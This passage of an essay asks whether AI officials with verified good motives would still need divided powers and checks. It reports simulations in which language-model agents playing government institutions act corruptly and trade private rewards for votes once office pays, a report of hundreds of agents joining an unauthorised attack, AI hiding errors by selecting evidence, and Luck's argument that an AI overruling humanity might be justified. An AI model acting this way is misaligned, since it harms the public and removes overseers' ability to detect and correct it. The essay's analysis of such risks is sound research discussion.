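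These figures don't show how much authority the systems have. One entry may be a chatbot that summarises documents, while another may sort every claim for a benefit. Many uses are far from being full AI officials. ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026) reports that the software company Salesforce has promised that its agents at the Internal Revenue Service will not pay out money or make final decisions. The same article cites a survey, sponsored by a company that sells such tools, in which 15% of federal technology executives said their agencies already used AI agents and another 53% said they were exploring or piloting them.

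Newer counts for single agencies suggest that the total is out of date. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reports that the FBI listed 50 uses in January 2026, but its chief AI officer later gave a figure of 139. The bureau had nine high-impact systems in operation in January and had not completed the required risk management for any of them. Agencies are supposed to describe testing, monitoring and appeals for every high-impact system, but Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed ones lacked some of the required information.

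Staff cuts may weaken the checks further. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the Agriculture Department, who said in October that the government no longer has the resources to keep a person involved in AI tasks. He would let AI agents do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous network monitoring. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection still wanted people involved, speaking at the same event. Rojas's limits sensibly guard against a system that exceeds its authority, but MiDAS stayed within its authority, and monitoring the network would not have revealed that its findings were wrong.

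### Language models in government roles

Modern language models can read a statute and explain a decision, which MiDAS could not, so they may need less correction. The best evidence comes from simulations, because few governments have given language models real authority. In Albania, for instance, Diella's promised role in procurement was still being developed a year after its appointment.

In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, S P and Kumaraguru (2026) had 21 to 28 AI agents each play a government institution, such as a treasury, a parliament or a court. The agents exchanged messages and took actions while another program tracked the results. The researchers tried six models in three stylised systems of government. The "communist" template concentrated executive power and planned the economy centrally. The "socialist" one had an elected parliament, a constitutional court and a mixed economy.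 The "federal" one copied the American separation of powers, with Congress, courts and an audit office.

The AI model Gemini 3 Flash then scored 28,112 segments of the transcripts for corruption, defined as the abuse of entrusted power for private benefit. A run counted as a governance failure if any segment passed a threshold for severity and confidence.

| Model | "Communist" | "Socialist" | "Federal" |
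|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5% | 30% | 75% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government mattered more than which model filled the roles, at least among models that did not fail almost everywhere. The first two rows support this. Claude's failure rate varied by 70 percentage points between templates, while Claude and GPT-5 mini never differed by more than 47.5 points within the same template. If that holds up, a government that picked the better-behaved of those two models but ignored the institutions around it would be neglecting the more important choice.

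The rest of the table is less supportive. Under the socialist template, failure rates ranged from 10% for Claude to 100% for three of the Qwen models. Changing the template made less difference than that to any one model. Even the smallest Qwen model, which did not fail in every run, had a failure rate 60 percentage points higher than Claude's under the socialist template. The ranking of the templates also varied by model. The socialist template was the safest for three models, but the 2B model failed in every socialist run and in 90% of federal ones. Claude did worst under the federal template, and GPT-5 mini did worst under the communist one.

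Each combination also had only eight to twelve runs. The 95% confidence interval for Claude's 10% is 0.3% to 44.5%, and the interval for its 80% is 44.4% to 97.5%. If the two templates were equivalent, a gap as large as Claude's would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the difference is probably real. Smaller gaps in the table, such as GPT-5 mini's 87.5% against 75%, are very little evidence of a difference.

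The scoring is another reason for doubt. There were about 180 runs, so each contained roughly 150 segments, and one mistaken flag was enough to mark a whole run as a failure. If the judge wrongly flagged just 1% of innocent segments, it would fail almost four-fifths of innocent runs. Claude's 10% shows that false alarms cannot have been that common everywhere, but they might be more common in transcripts about some institutions than others. The researchers compared the judge with people on 200 segments. The human majority agreed with 82% of the judge's reports of corruption, and the judge caught 74% of the cases that people identified.

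Claude scored worst under the federal template, which had Madison's separated branches, so the result doesn't vindicate Madison. It doesn't refute him either, because the experiment never compared divided power with undivided power while holding everything else fixed. The socialist template also had a parliament, a court and an electoral commission, and the templates differed in their economies, ministries and number of agents. It is also unclear whether the agents resembled officials with verified goals. The paper's appendix refers to random "agent alignment draws" without explaining whether these gave some characters worse dispositions. It also concludes that light safeguards, such as a charter banning bribes, helped in some settings, but gives no figures for them.

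### When the manager's job came with a salary

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of office much better by changing one rule at a time in a simple game. Five agents each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among them. If everyone contributes everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens. But an agent gets back only 0.32 tokens for each one it contributes, so it always earns more by keeping its own tokens and sharing in what the others contribute.

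One agent acts as manager, sees what each of the others gave, and can fine or reward them. Every five rounds the agents vote for a manager, and they can send private messages beforehand. In one experiment, all five agents ran on the same model. The researchers compared games in which the manager earned nothing extra with games in which the job paid five tokens a round. They counted private messages that offered a deal, typically a reward in exchange for a vote.

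| Model | Deal offers per 100 agent-rounds, unpaid manager | Paid manager |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

The paper's own figures show that three of the six models began trading private favours once the job was paid, although its headline claim is that five did. Claude and Qwen were already offering such trades and then offered more, while GPT-4o never offered any.

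Some of the changes are slight. Five games of 20 rounds with five agents give 500 agent-rounds, so Grok's rate amounts to about seven messages, which could all have come from one game. Seyedin and colleagues don't report how much results varied between games, but two of their experiments happen to put Gemini in the same situation, with no manager and no messages. It contributed to the pool 96% of the time in one and 55.5% in the other. Differences of a few points in this study therefore don't establish a real effect, though Gemini's rise from no offers to about 36 is harder to dismiss.

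A deal offer isn't always corrupt. In one offer, Claude, as a candidate, promised to push for high contributions and reward agents that cooperated, then asked for a vote. Human politicians make similar promises in their manifestos, though usually in public. Groups with a Claude manager also earned the most.

The study's greatest limit is that every agent was instructed to maximise its own total earnings. Because the researchers supplied this ambition, the game cannot show that a selfless official would become corrupt once it was paid. It does show how a test can miss what an official will do in office. An auditor who had watched Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok only in the unpaid game would have found no vote-trading and might have certified all three. Nobody retrained them before the paid game, but the salary gave them a new reason to trade votes.

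Madison's worry that power changes rulers therefore applies even to a model whose underlying goals stay the same, because holding office may put it in circumstances where those goals lead to different conduct. An auditor can test for this by putting a copy of the model in a simulated paid office before the real appointment. But the auditor has to think of including a salary in the test, and real offices differ from tests in many ways at once. Someone who observes the model in office, and has the power to act on the evidence, can see how it behaves in circumstances the auditor did not foresee.

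Outside correction worked well in parts of the game. Grok contributed in only 16% of its turns without a manager, and in all of them when a manager could punish it. Punishment also moved Qwen from never contributing to contributing in 56% to 76% of its turns, although Qwen still broke many of its promises.

Elections rarely replaced the manager. Groups made up of a single model never did so in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in four out of 48. The challengers usually split the vote, and voters may also have had little reason to want a change, because most groups with a manager cooperated almost perfectly. Still, elections that never remove anyone haven't been shown to work as a check, and copies of one model make poor checks on one another. METR reported in August 2026 that, outside the laboratory, about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents had joined the same unauthorised attack, which shows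 that many agents can fail together even when each could have declined.

### Failures that stay out of sight

Courts stopped MiDAS and Robodebt because claimants eventually found out what was happening and complained. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that AI could make such discovery less likely. The title refers to imperial China, where emperors kept the final say but officials controlled which documents reached them and drafted the replies. An AI system that selects the evidence and writes the recommendation is in a similar position, even if a person signs every decision. Errors may then go unnoticed in routine processing, so that no one outside the agency hears of them.

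To test part of this, Niu compared ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024, using a United Nations index of online public services and a public database of AI incidents. When a country's index score rose by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the likelihood that the database contained any incident from that country the following year fell by about ten percentage points. Where incidents did become public, more digital services were not associated with a lower rate of them.

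This evidence is weak. It rests on 80 observations, and the main estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level, which is looser than the usual 5%. A second method produced a result significant at the 5% level but could include only six of the countries. The database also relies on press reports and covers all kinds of AI failures, including those of private companies, so many of them may have little to do with a government's online services. Niu accepts that one cannot tell from the data whether a country has fewer failures or hides them better.

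That last limit is the paper's most important point, because the public has the same difficulty. A clean record doesn't show whether an agency made no mistakes or its mistakes never surfaced. Robodebt looked more successful than it was while the tribunal's rulings stayed unpublished. This problem affects Mansbridge's advice to rely on complaints instead of constant inspection. Complaints are effective and take few resources when people can tell that an official has wronged them, but a claimant who receives a fluent, confident letter refusing her benefits may assume it is correct.

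Niu proposes that systems record both what they used and what they left out. In a benefits office, the file would show that the system had found a letter from the claimant's doctor and excluded it, perhaps because it was too old or too long to fit. Reviewers could then search thousands of files for patterns, such as the regular omission of evidence from one kind of clinic, without understanding how the model works internally. Such a record might have exposed Robodebt's averaging quickly, since each file would have shown that nobody had looked at the fortnightly payslips. But the department already knew that, so the record would have helped only if someone outside the department had the right to read it and the power to stop the scheme.

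## Would officials with good motives still need divided powers?

Suppose verification worked perfectly. Everyone could see that the AI officials wanted what was good for the public, nobody had captured the auditors, and no president or company could redirect the systems afterwards. These officials could still make mistakes. Madison thought honest people also reason badly, and Robodebt did great harm even though its software had no selfish motive. But a good appeals office might be enough to deal with mistakes, and in time the officials might make fewer of them than the people reviewing their work. A stronger case for divided power would need reasons that apply even to officials who are good and seldom wrong.

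### Why angels would need a government

Kavka (1995), in *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government*, disputes Madison's claim that a population of angels would need no government. According to a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, his main idea is that morally flawless people can still have legitimate conflicts. For example, two villages of angels on the same river could conflict without either being selfish if one wanted to build a dam to power its hospital and the other wanted to protect the salmon that feed its children.

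Kavka doubts that the angels would keep settling their disagreements by talking until they agreed, and he adapts a model from Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* to explain why. Some angels always compromise, some never do, and others, whom he calls avengers, stop compromising with anyone who has refused to compromise with them. If newcomers copy the angels who tend to get their way, those who always compromise become less common. The society may end up with mostly avengers or mostly angels who never compromise, and over a very long time it may switch between the two. The newcomers do nothing immoral by copying, because an angel can reasonably decide that the salmon matter more than agreement.

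Kavka also considers whether the angels could promise to obey an arbitrator. Angels who cared about something more than keeping promises would refuse to promise, or would break their word when the arbitrator ruled against it. If somebody imposed the rulings by force, the angels would in effect have a government.

In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that even angels who needed no threats could use lawmakers to coordinate their actions and judges to settle disputes about the facts and the meaning of the laws. Rogers gives a simple example in *Government Is Not a Necessary Evil*. No moral truth determines which side of the road to drive on, so good people who don't know everything still benefit from an authority that picks one.

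The Bleeding Heart Libertarians post disputes that people who contribute willingly to public goods and never violate anyone's rights would need a state, and it treats the philosopher Christopher Freiman's reply to Kavka as decisive. Perhaps a trusted adviser could tell everyone which side of the road to drive on without having any power to force them. But this dispute matters little for AI officials, because the people they would govern are not angels and plainly need a government. The relevant claim is Madison's other one, that angels who govern would need no controls. Kavka planned to argue against that claim in a book called *Governing Angels*, but he died in 1994 before finishing it.

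### From one government to several branches

A single official could do everything that Kavka's and Raz's angels need. It could choose which side of the road to drive on, rule on the dam and enforce the ruling, probably faster than three branches that had to wait for one another. These arguments therefore show that angels would need government and law, but a case for dividing that government requires a further premise.

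Disagreement among good people may be a reason to divide power even when officials have good motives. If the villagers can disagree about the dam without either side being at fault, so can good officials. Even if auditors proved that an AI official sincerely wanted the best for both villages, they would not have shown that its choice was right. The village that lost could reasonably ask why that official's judgement should be final. This is a reason to let people take part in decisions and challenge them, but it doesn't show that they need three branches to do so.

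The German philosopher Immanuel Kant came closer to an argument for three powers. According to Ripstein's *Force and Freedom* (2009), Kant thought that people without public institutions face three problems. Suppose a farmer fences off a field and calls it hers. Nobody has given her the authority to impose a new duty on everyone else to keep out. If someone walks in anyway, she has no right to use force on behalf of the community. And if a neighbour claims that the fence is on his land, neither of them has to accept the other's opinion. Making law, enforcing it and judging disputes solve these problems in turn, and no private person has the authority to do any of them, however good she is.

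This is a good argument that the three tasks differ in kind, but different tasks don't always need different people. A country doctor may diagnose, prescribe and operate, and her patients may be glad that she does all three.

### A rule, a hearing and then enforcement

Waldron (2013), in *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice*, looks for a reason to separate the tasks of government that doesn't depend on fear of concentrated power. He complains that the classic writers hardly gave one. Montesquieu warned that a judge who was also the legislator would have arbitrary power over citizens, which is close to saying that joining the powers is bad because it joins them. Madison quoted Montesquieu and added little.

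Waldron finds a better argument in the English philosopher John Locke. Legislators who must live under their own laws have a reason to make fair ones, but only if they can't exempt themselves when the laws are enforced. Because Locke's argument assumes that lawmakers face temptation, verified good motives would largely answer it. But an AI lawmaker would never claim a disability benefit or pay income tax, so it would not live under its own laws even if it applied them impartially. Its developers would have to find another way to make it take the burdens of those laws seriously.

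Waldron's own argument would apply even if officials were never tempted to abuse their power. He thinks the state should act against a person only after a series of separate steps, which he calls "articulated governance". A legislature first debates and passes a general rule without aiming it at anyone in particular. People then have time to learn the rule and plan their lives around it. If officials think someone has broken it, a court hears her side and decides. The executive then carries out the court's decision.

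Waldron's example is the writer Voltaire, whom a nobleman's servants beat on their master's orders. Voltaire complained and ended up in the Bastille. The beating was outrageous partly because he had done nothing to deserve it, but Waldron argues that even a deserved beating should have come long after a law forbade what Voltaire had done, and after a hearing at which he could face his accusers. If Waldron is right, the law and the hearing are needed even when officials are good and reach the correct result.

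Suppose a perfectly honest benefits system works out that a woman has been overpaid and takes the money back from her bank account overnight. Even if the calculation is correct, she learns of the rule, the accusation and the penalty all at once, and nobody has asked her anything. The earlier steps in Waldron's sequence could have helped in the case of Robodebt, because the government would have had to defend income averaging in parliament before sending any letters.

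Waldron takes seriously the possibility that one official could take all the steps, as long as it kept them apart. In the Diplock courts of Northern Ireland, which tried many cases without juries during the Troubles, a judge would formally give himself the directions he would have given a jury, then make findings of fact, and pass sentence only after reaching a guilty verdict. That is much better than having a ruler who simply lashes out. But Waldron thinks separating the steps in one's mind is not enough, because people sometimes fail to keep them apart. Even Thomas Hobbes, who wanted his all-powerful sovereign to publish laws before enforcing them, wrote that the sovereign is not bound by those laws because he can repeal them whenever he likes.

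AI officials might be less likely than human ones to blur the roles of writing rules, judging cases and enforcing judgments. Engineers could give each role to a separate copy of a system, with no access to the other copies' files. The judging copy would not know what the rule-writing copy had hoped to achieve, and tiredness or haste would not lead it to blur the roles. This weakens Waldron's case for separate institutions, which he made with human rulers in mind.

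It doesn't remove the case, because he also wants each step to let the public take part. Elected representatives argue about the rule, and the woman argues about her own case. If three copies exchanged files at midnight instead, neither the representatives nor the woman would have that chance. An AI government could pass a rule and begin enforcing it in the same second, but people might need months to adjust, so some delay is useful however fast and reliable the officials are.

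Waldron keeps the separation of powers distinct from checks and balances, so his argument does not support vetoes or impeachment. The steps he wants can also harm the people they are meant to respect. Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State*, agree that agencies must show people care and respect, but warn that too many procedures can keep people from getting help in time. They add that the traditional ideal of applying settled rules to individual cases fits poorly with expert work that depends on probabilities and margins of error.

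Waldron's argument is therefore most convincing when the state punishes someone or takes her money, and weaker when it gives her something. A destitute claimant would probably rather have her benefit today than after a dignified hearing, though she would want the hearing if her claim were denied.

### Freedom under a kind master

People can object to being at someone's mercy even when he treats them well. The philosopher Philip Pettit built his republican theory of freedom, named after the Roman republic, on this objection. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, restates the theory's central example of a slave who is unfree no matter how much latitude the master allows. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies the theory to AI and contrasts it with what Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, the absence of obstacles to action. A slave whose master never interfered might have plenty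 of negative liberty but would still be under the master's power.

For Pettit, domination means being subject to another's arbitrary power to interfere, whether or not the other uses it. Power is arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to respect the interests of the people affected, as they themselves see them. Not all interference is therefore domination. A tax takes people's money, but it need not dominate them if they can challenge it in public and in court and vote out the government that imposed it.

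Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses this theory to argue against the hope that a superintelligent AI would be safe if it cared about people. "The pets of kind owners are still pets," he writes. He thinks a government's power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason", meaning that the government must justify what it does and unconvinced citizens must be able to stop it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. A superintelligence could presumably defeat any attempt to stop it, so people would depend on its goodwill for as long as it existed.

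Sparrow's conclusion doesn't apply directly to most AI officials, because a ministry could switch off a benefits system, for example, at any time. But a claimant can't switch it off, and if the system also decided her appeal, she could rely only on its kindness. She needs someone outside the system's control who can overrule it. Pettit's theory therefore gives good reason to keep independent courts, free elections and a power to remove officials, however good those officials are. It supports checks more directly than it supports separation, and it offers little guidance on finer details such as whether a legislature should have two houses.

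Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could dominate anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains that writers in Pettit's tradition think only agents can dominate, while others think whole systems can. It mentions warehouse workers whose hours an algorithm cuts and who usually have no way to contest the decision. Even if the algorithm is not an agent, the workers may still be under the power of whoever can change its instructions. A benefits claimant would likewise be under the power of the minister in charge, so denying that AI can dominate people doesn't make checks unnecessary.

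### Could a good disposition count as a check?

A strong reply in defence of verified AI officials is that their good motives might be provably permanent. A kind master is still a threat because he might change his mind or sell the slave to someone worse. In Pettit's republican tradition, people need protection that would hold even if the powerful wanted to interfere. But suppose auditors could prove that an AI benefits system would never want to mistreat a claimant, whatever happened. Its disposition might then protect claimants as securely as a law.

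Republican theorists already give some weight to people's dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem for their theory, which is that a class of students could always gang up and drive their professor out of the room. If that mere possibility amounted to domination, everybody would always be dominated, and complaining about it would be pointless. The usual answer is that students have no reason to expect others to join in, so they lack the ability in the relevant sense. Costa, in *Civic virtue in non-ideal republics*, goes further and argues that laws and social norms cannot reliably protect freedom unless citizens also have stable virtues. If a neighbour's settled character can help make someone free, it is hard to see why an official's never could.

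Sparrow concedes that human freedom could survive if the AI's design made it impossible for it to want to act against humanity's interests. But he doubts that anyone could build such a superintelligence, or that something with such fixed desires would really be an agent. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, has a good answer to the doubt about agency. Most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody concludes that they are not agents.

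The better answer to the reply is that freedom depends on who has control as well as on whether anything bad will happen. Luck quotes a definition on which power over someone is arbitrary unless effective rules or procedures let that person control how it is used. Imagine a benefits system with a proven and unchangeable concern for its claimants' health. It pays a heavy smoker in food vouchers because he spends cash on cigarettes. The system will never become cruel, and it may be right about what would make him live longer, but he wants the cash and it can ignore his objections. Sparrow raises a related worry that an AI with fixed motives might keep pursuing an idea of people's interests that they no longer share.

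The smoker would have some control if voters could change the system's aims and an independent tribunal could hear his complaint about the vouchers, but that control would come from the election and the tribunal, not from the system's good motives. A proven good disposition can make abuse very unlikely. This is a great benefit and a reason to make checks less burdensome. But people are free in Pettit's sense only if someone outside the system still has power over it.

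Luck also questions whether people should want as much of this freedom as possible. He imagines a future in which luxury has corrupted humanity, and people decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten their comfort. An AI that could never act against human interests would let them do it, while one that could overrule them would prevent the slaughter. Luck thinks the second outcome is clearly better, even though the AI dominates humanity. He compares the AI's power to that of parents, which their children can't control. He acknowledges that adults are not children, and he is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to have such power.

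His example shows that freedom from domination can be outweighed, but most official decisions are more like the vouchers and the dam than the destruction of a civilisation. The fact that an official would stop a massacre doesn't justify its overruling people on questions where decent people disagree. A constitution could also let courts block atrocities without giving any official unchecked power over everything else.

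### Would people with different values keep the checks?

People with different philosophies can all support separated powers. A Catholic might support them because all human beings are sinners, a socialist because the rich could buy a single ruler, and a libertarian because any strong government threatens property. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls called this an overlapping consensus, in which people with different moral and religious views accept the same political principles, each for their own moral reasons. Sunstein has described a looser version, the incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on a practice without agreeing on why it is right.

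Perfect verification would affect these supporters differently. The Catholic supports divided powers because officials sin, so that reason would not apply to a sinless AI official. The libertarian might be as worried as before, because an honest official could still believe in high taxes. Seemingly solid support for divided powers could therefore shrink even though nobody's values had changed.

Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a truce, which lasts only while neither side expects to win. Some invented numbers show how verification could break a truce. Suppose a country has three groups with different values. Each group values an unchecked AI official with its own values at 10, a government with checks at 6, and an unchecked official with a rival's values at 0. If each is equally likely to end up choosing the unchecked official, the comparison for every group is:

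Expected value without checks = (10 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3

Value with checks = 6

All three groups keep the checks. But a group would abandon them if it were more than 60% sure of gaining control, because it would then expect more than 6 without them.

A compromise could also endanger the checks, or perhaps offer a better opportunity. If the groups could write a set of values that each rated at 7, all three would prefer an unchecked official with those values to a government with checks. No group would have to defeat the others or act out of ambition.

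These figures assume that an official really has the values its supporters think it has. If there is some doubt about that, and an official with the wrong values is worth 0, unchecked power becomes less attractive to everyone:

| Doubt about the official's values | Chance of control at which a group would abandon checks | Value of the compromise official |
|---|---|---|
| None | Above 60% | 7.0 |
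| 10% | Above 67% | 6.3 |
| 25% | Above 80% | 5.3 |
| 40% | Never | 4.2 |

With a 40% doubt about whether an unchecked official can be trusted, even a group that was certain to win would gain nothing by dropping the checks. The compromise is better than checks only if that doubt is below about 14%. So a truce like this holds partly because nobody can trust an unchecked official, even one on their own side. Verification would weaken that shared caution, especially in a country where one group expected to stay in power.

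Groups may also misjudge their chances of winning. If each of the three thought it had a 65% chance, all of them would vote to abolish the checks, even though their chances can't add up to more than 100%. If their real chances were equal, each would get only 3.3 on average.

Other changes to the numbers would strengthen the case for checks. Losing to a rival might be much worse than 0, especially if the rival's officials were so loyal that they would never refuse an order. If each group valued that outcome at −10, it would give up the checks only if it were more than 80% sure of winning. Verified officials could also improve a divided government from within, for example by cutting delays. If they raised its value from 6 to 7.5, no group would prefer the compromise worth 7.

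The compromise might also suit people less as their values change. Suppose it is worth 7 to everyone for the first ten years and 5 for the next thirty. The average over forty years is 5.5, which is less than the government with checks would have provided. People could avoid this by keeping the power to replace the official after ten years, but that power is itself a check.

This arithmetic doesn't apply to people who think it is wrong to rule others without giving them a say, because they would not value their own unchecked official at 10. If they valued it at 5, they would keep the checks even if they were certain to win. Waldron and Pettit both offer reasons of this kind. The agreement would probably survive good verification best where many people accepted such reasons, and worst where people had supported checks only because they feared losing.

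### Could the public write the compromise?

Companies currently write the values of the leading AI models. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, argues that documents such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude can't give an AI system legitimate authority, because people often can't tell how the system reached a particular decision, and because the principles come from a private company instead of a political community that has argued about them. Perfect verification would greatly reduce this opacity, but it would only confirm that the system was following principles the public had never chosen.

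Abiri proposes that the public draft the constitution through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. The law would then require or strongly incentivize developers of the most advanced models in that country to train them on it. He calls this a thought experiment because it assumes that AI will transform who has power in society and that training a model on written principles works as its developers claim.

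In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran a small trial of the drafting stage. They asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them, then trained a model on the result. The organisers favoured rules that had support across groups with different opinions. The trial suggests that ordinary people can write principles for an AI system. Unlike a chatbot, however, a government can't decline to take sides on a question that divides the public, such as whether to build a dam.

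A compromise that the public wrote would have a much better claim to legitimacy than one that a company or a president imposed, but it would still have weaknesses as a replacement for divided power. A compromise worth 7 on average to each of three groups may be worth far less to some of their members, and people born later would have had no say in it. Its words would also need interpreting. Both villages might have voted for an official that "treats communities fairly", and each might sincerely think that fairness meant deciding the argument about the dam in its favor.

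If the public wrote the AI official's aims but the official decided what the text meant, the public would give up control over how it applied to them. Abiri's framework includes AI courts as well as public drafting. If judges whom the official did not control interpreted the text, and voters could amend it, the public might reasonably agree to drop many checks on everyday decisions. The constitution they agreed to would still separate the powers to write the official's aims, act on them and judge disputes about them.
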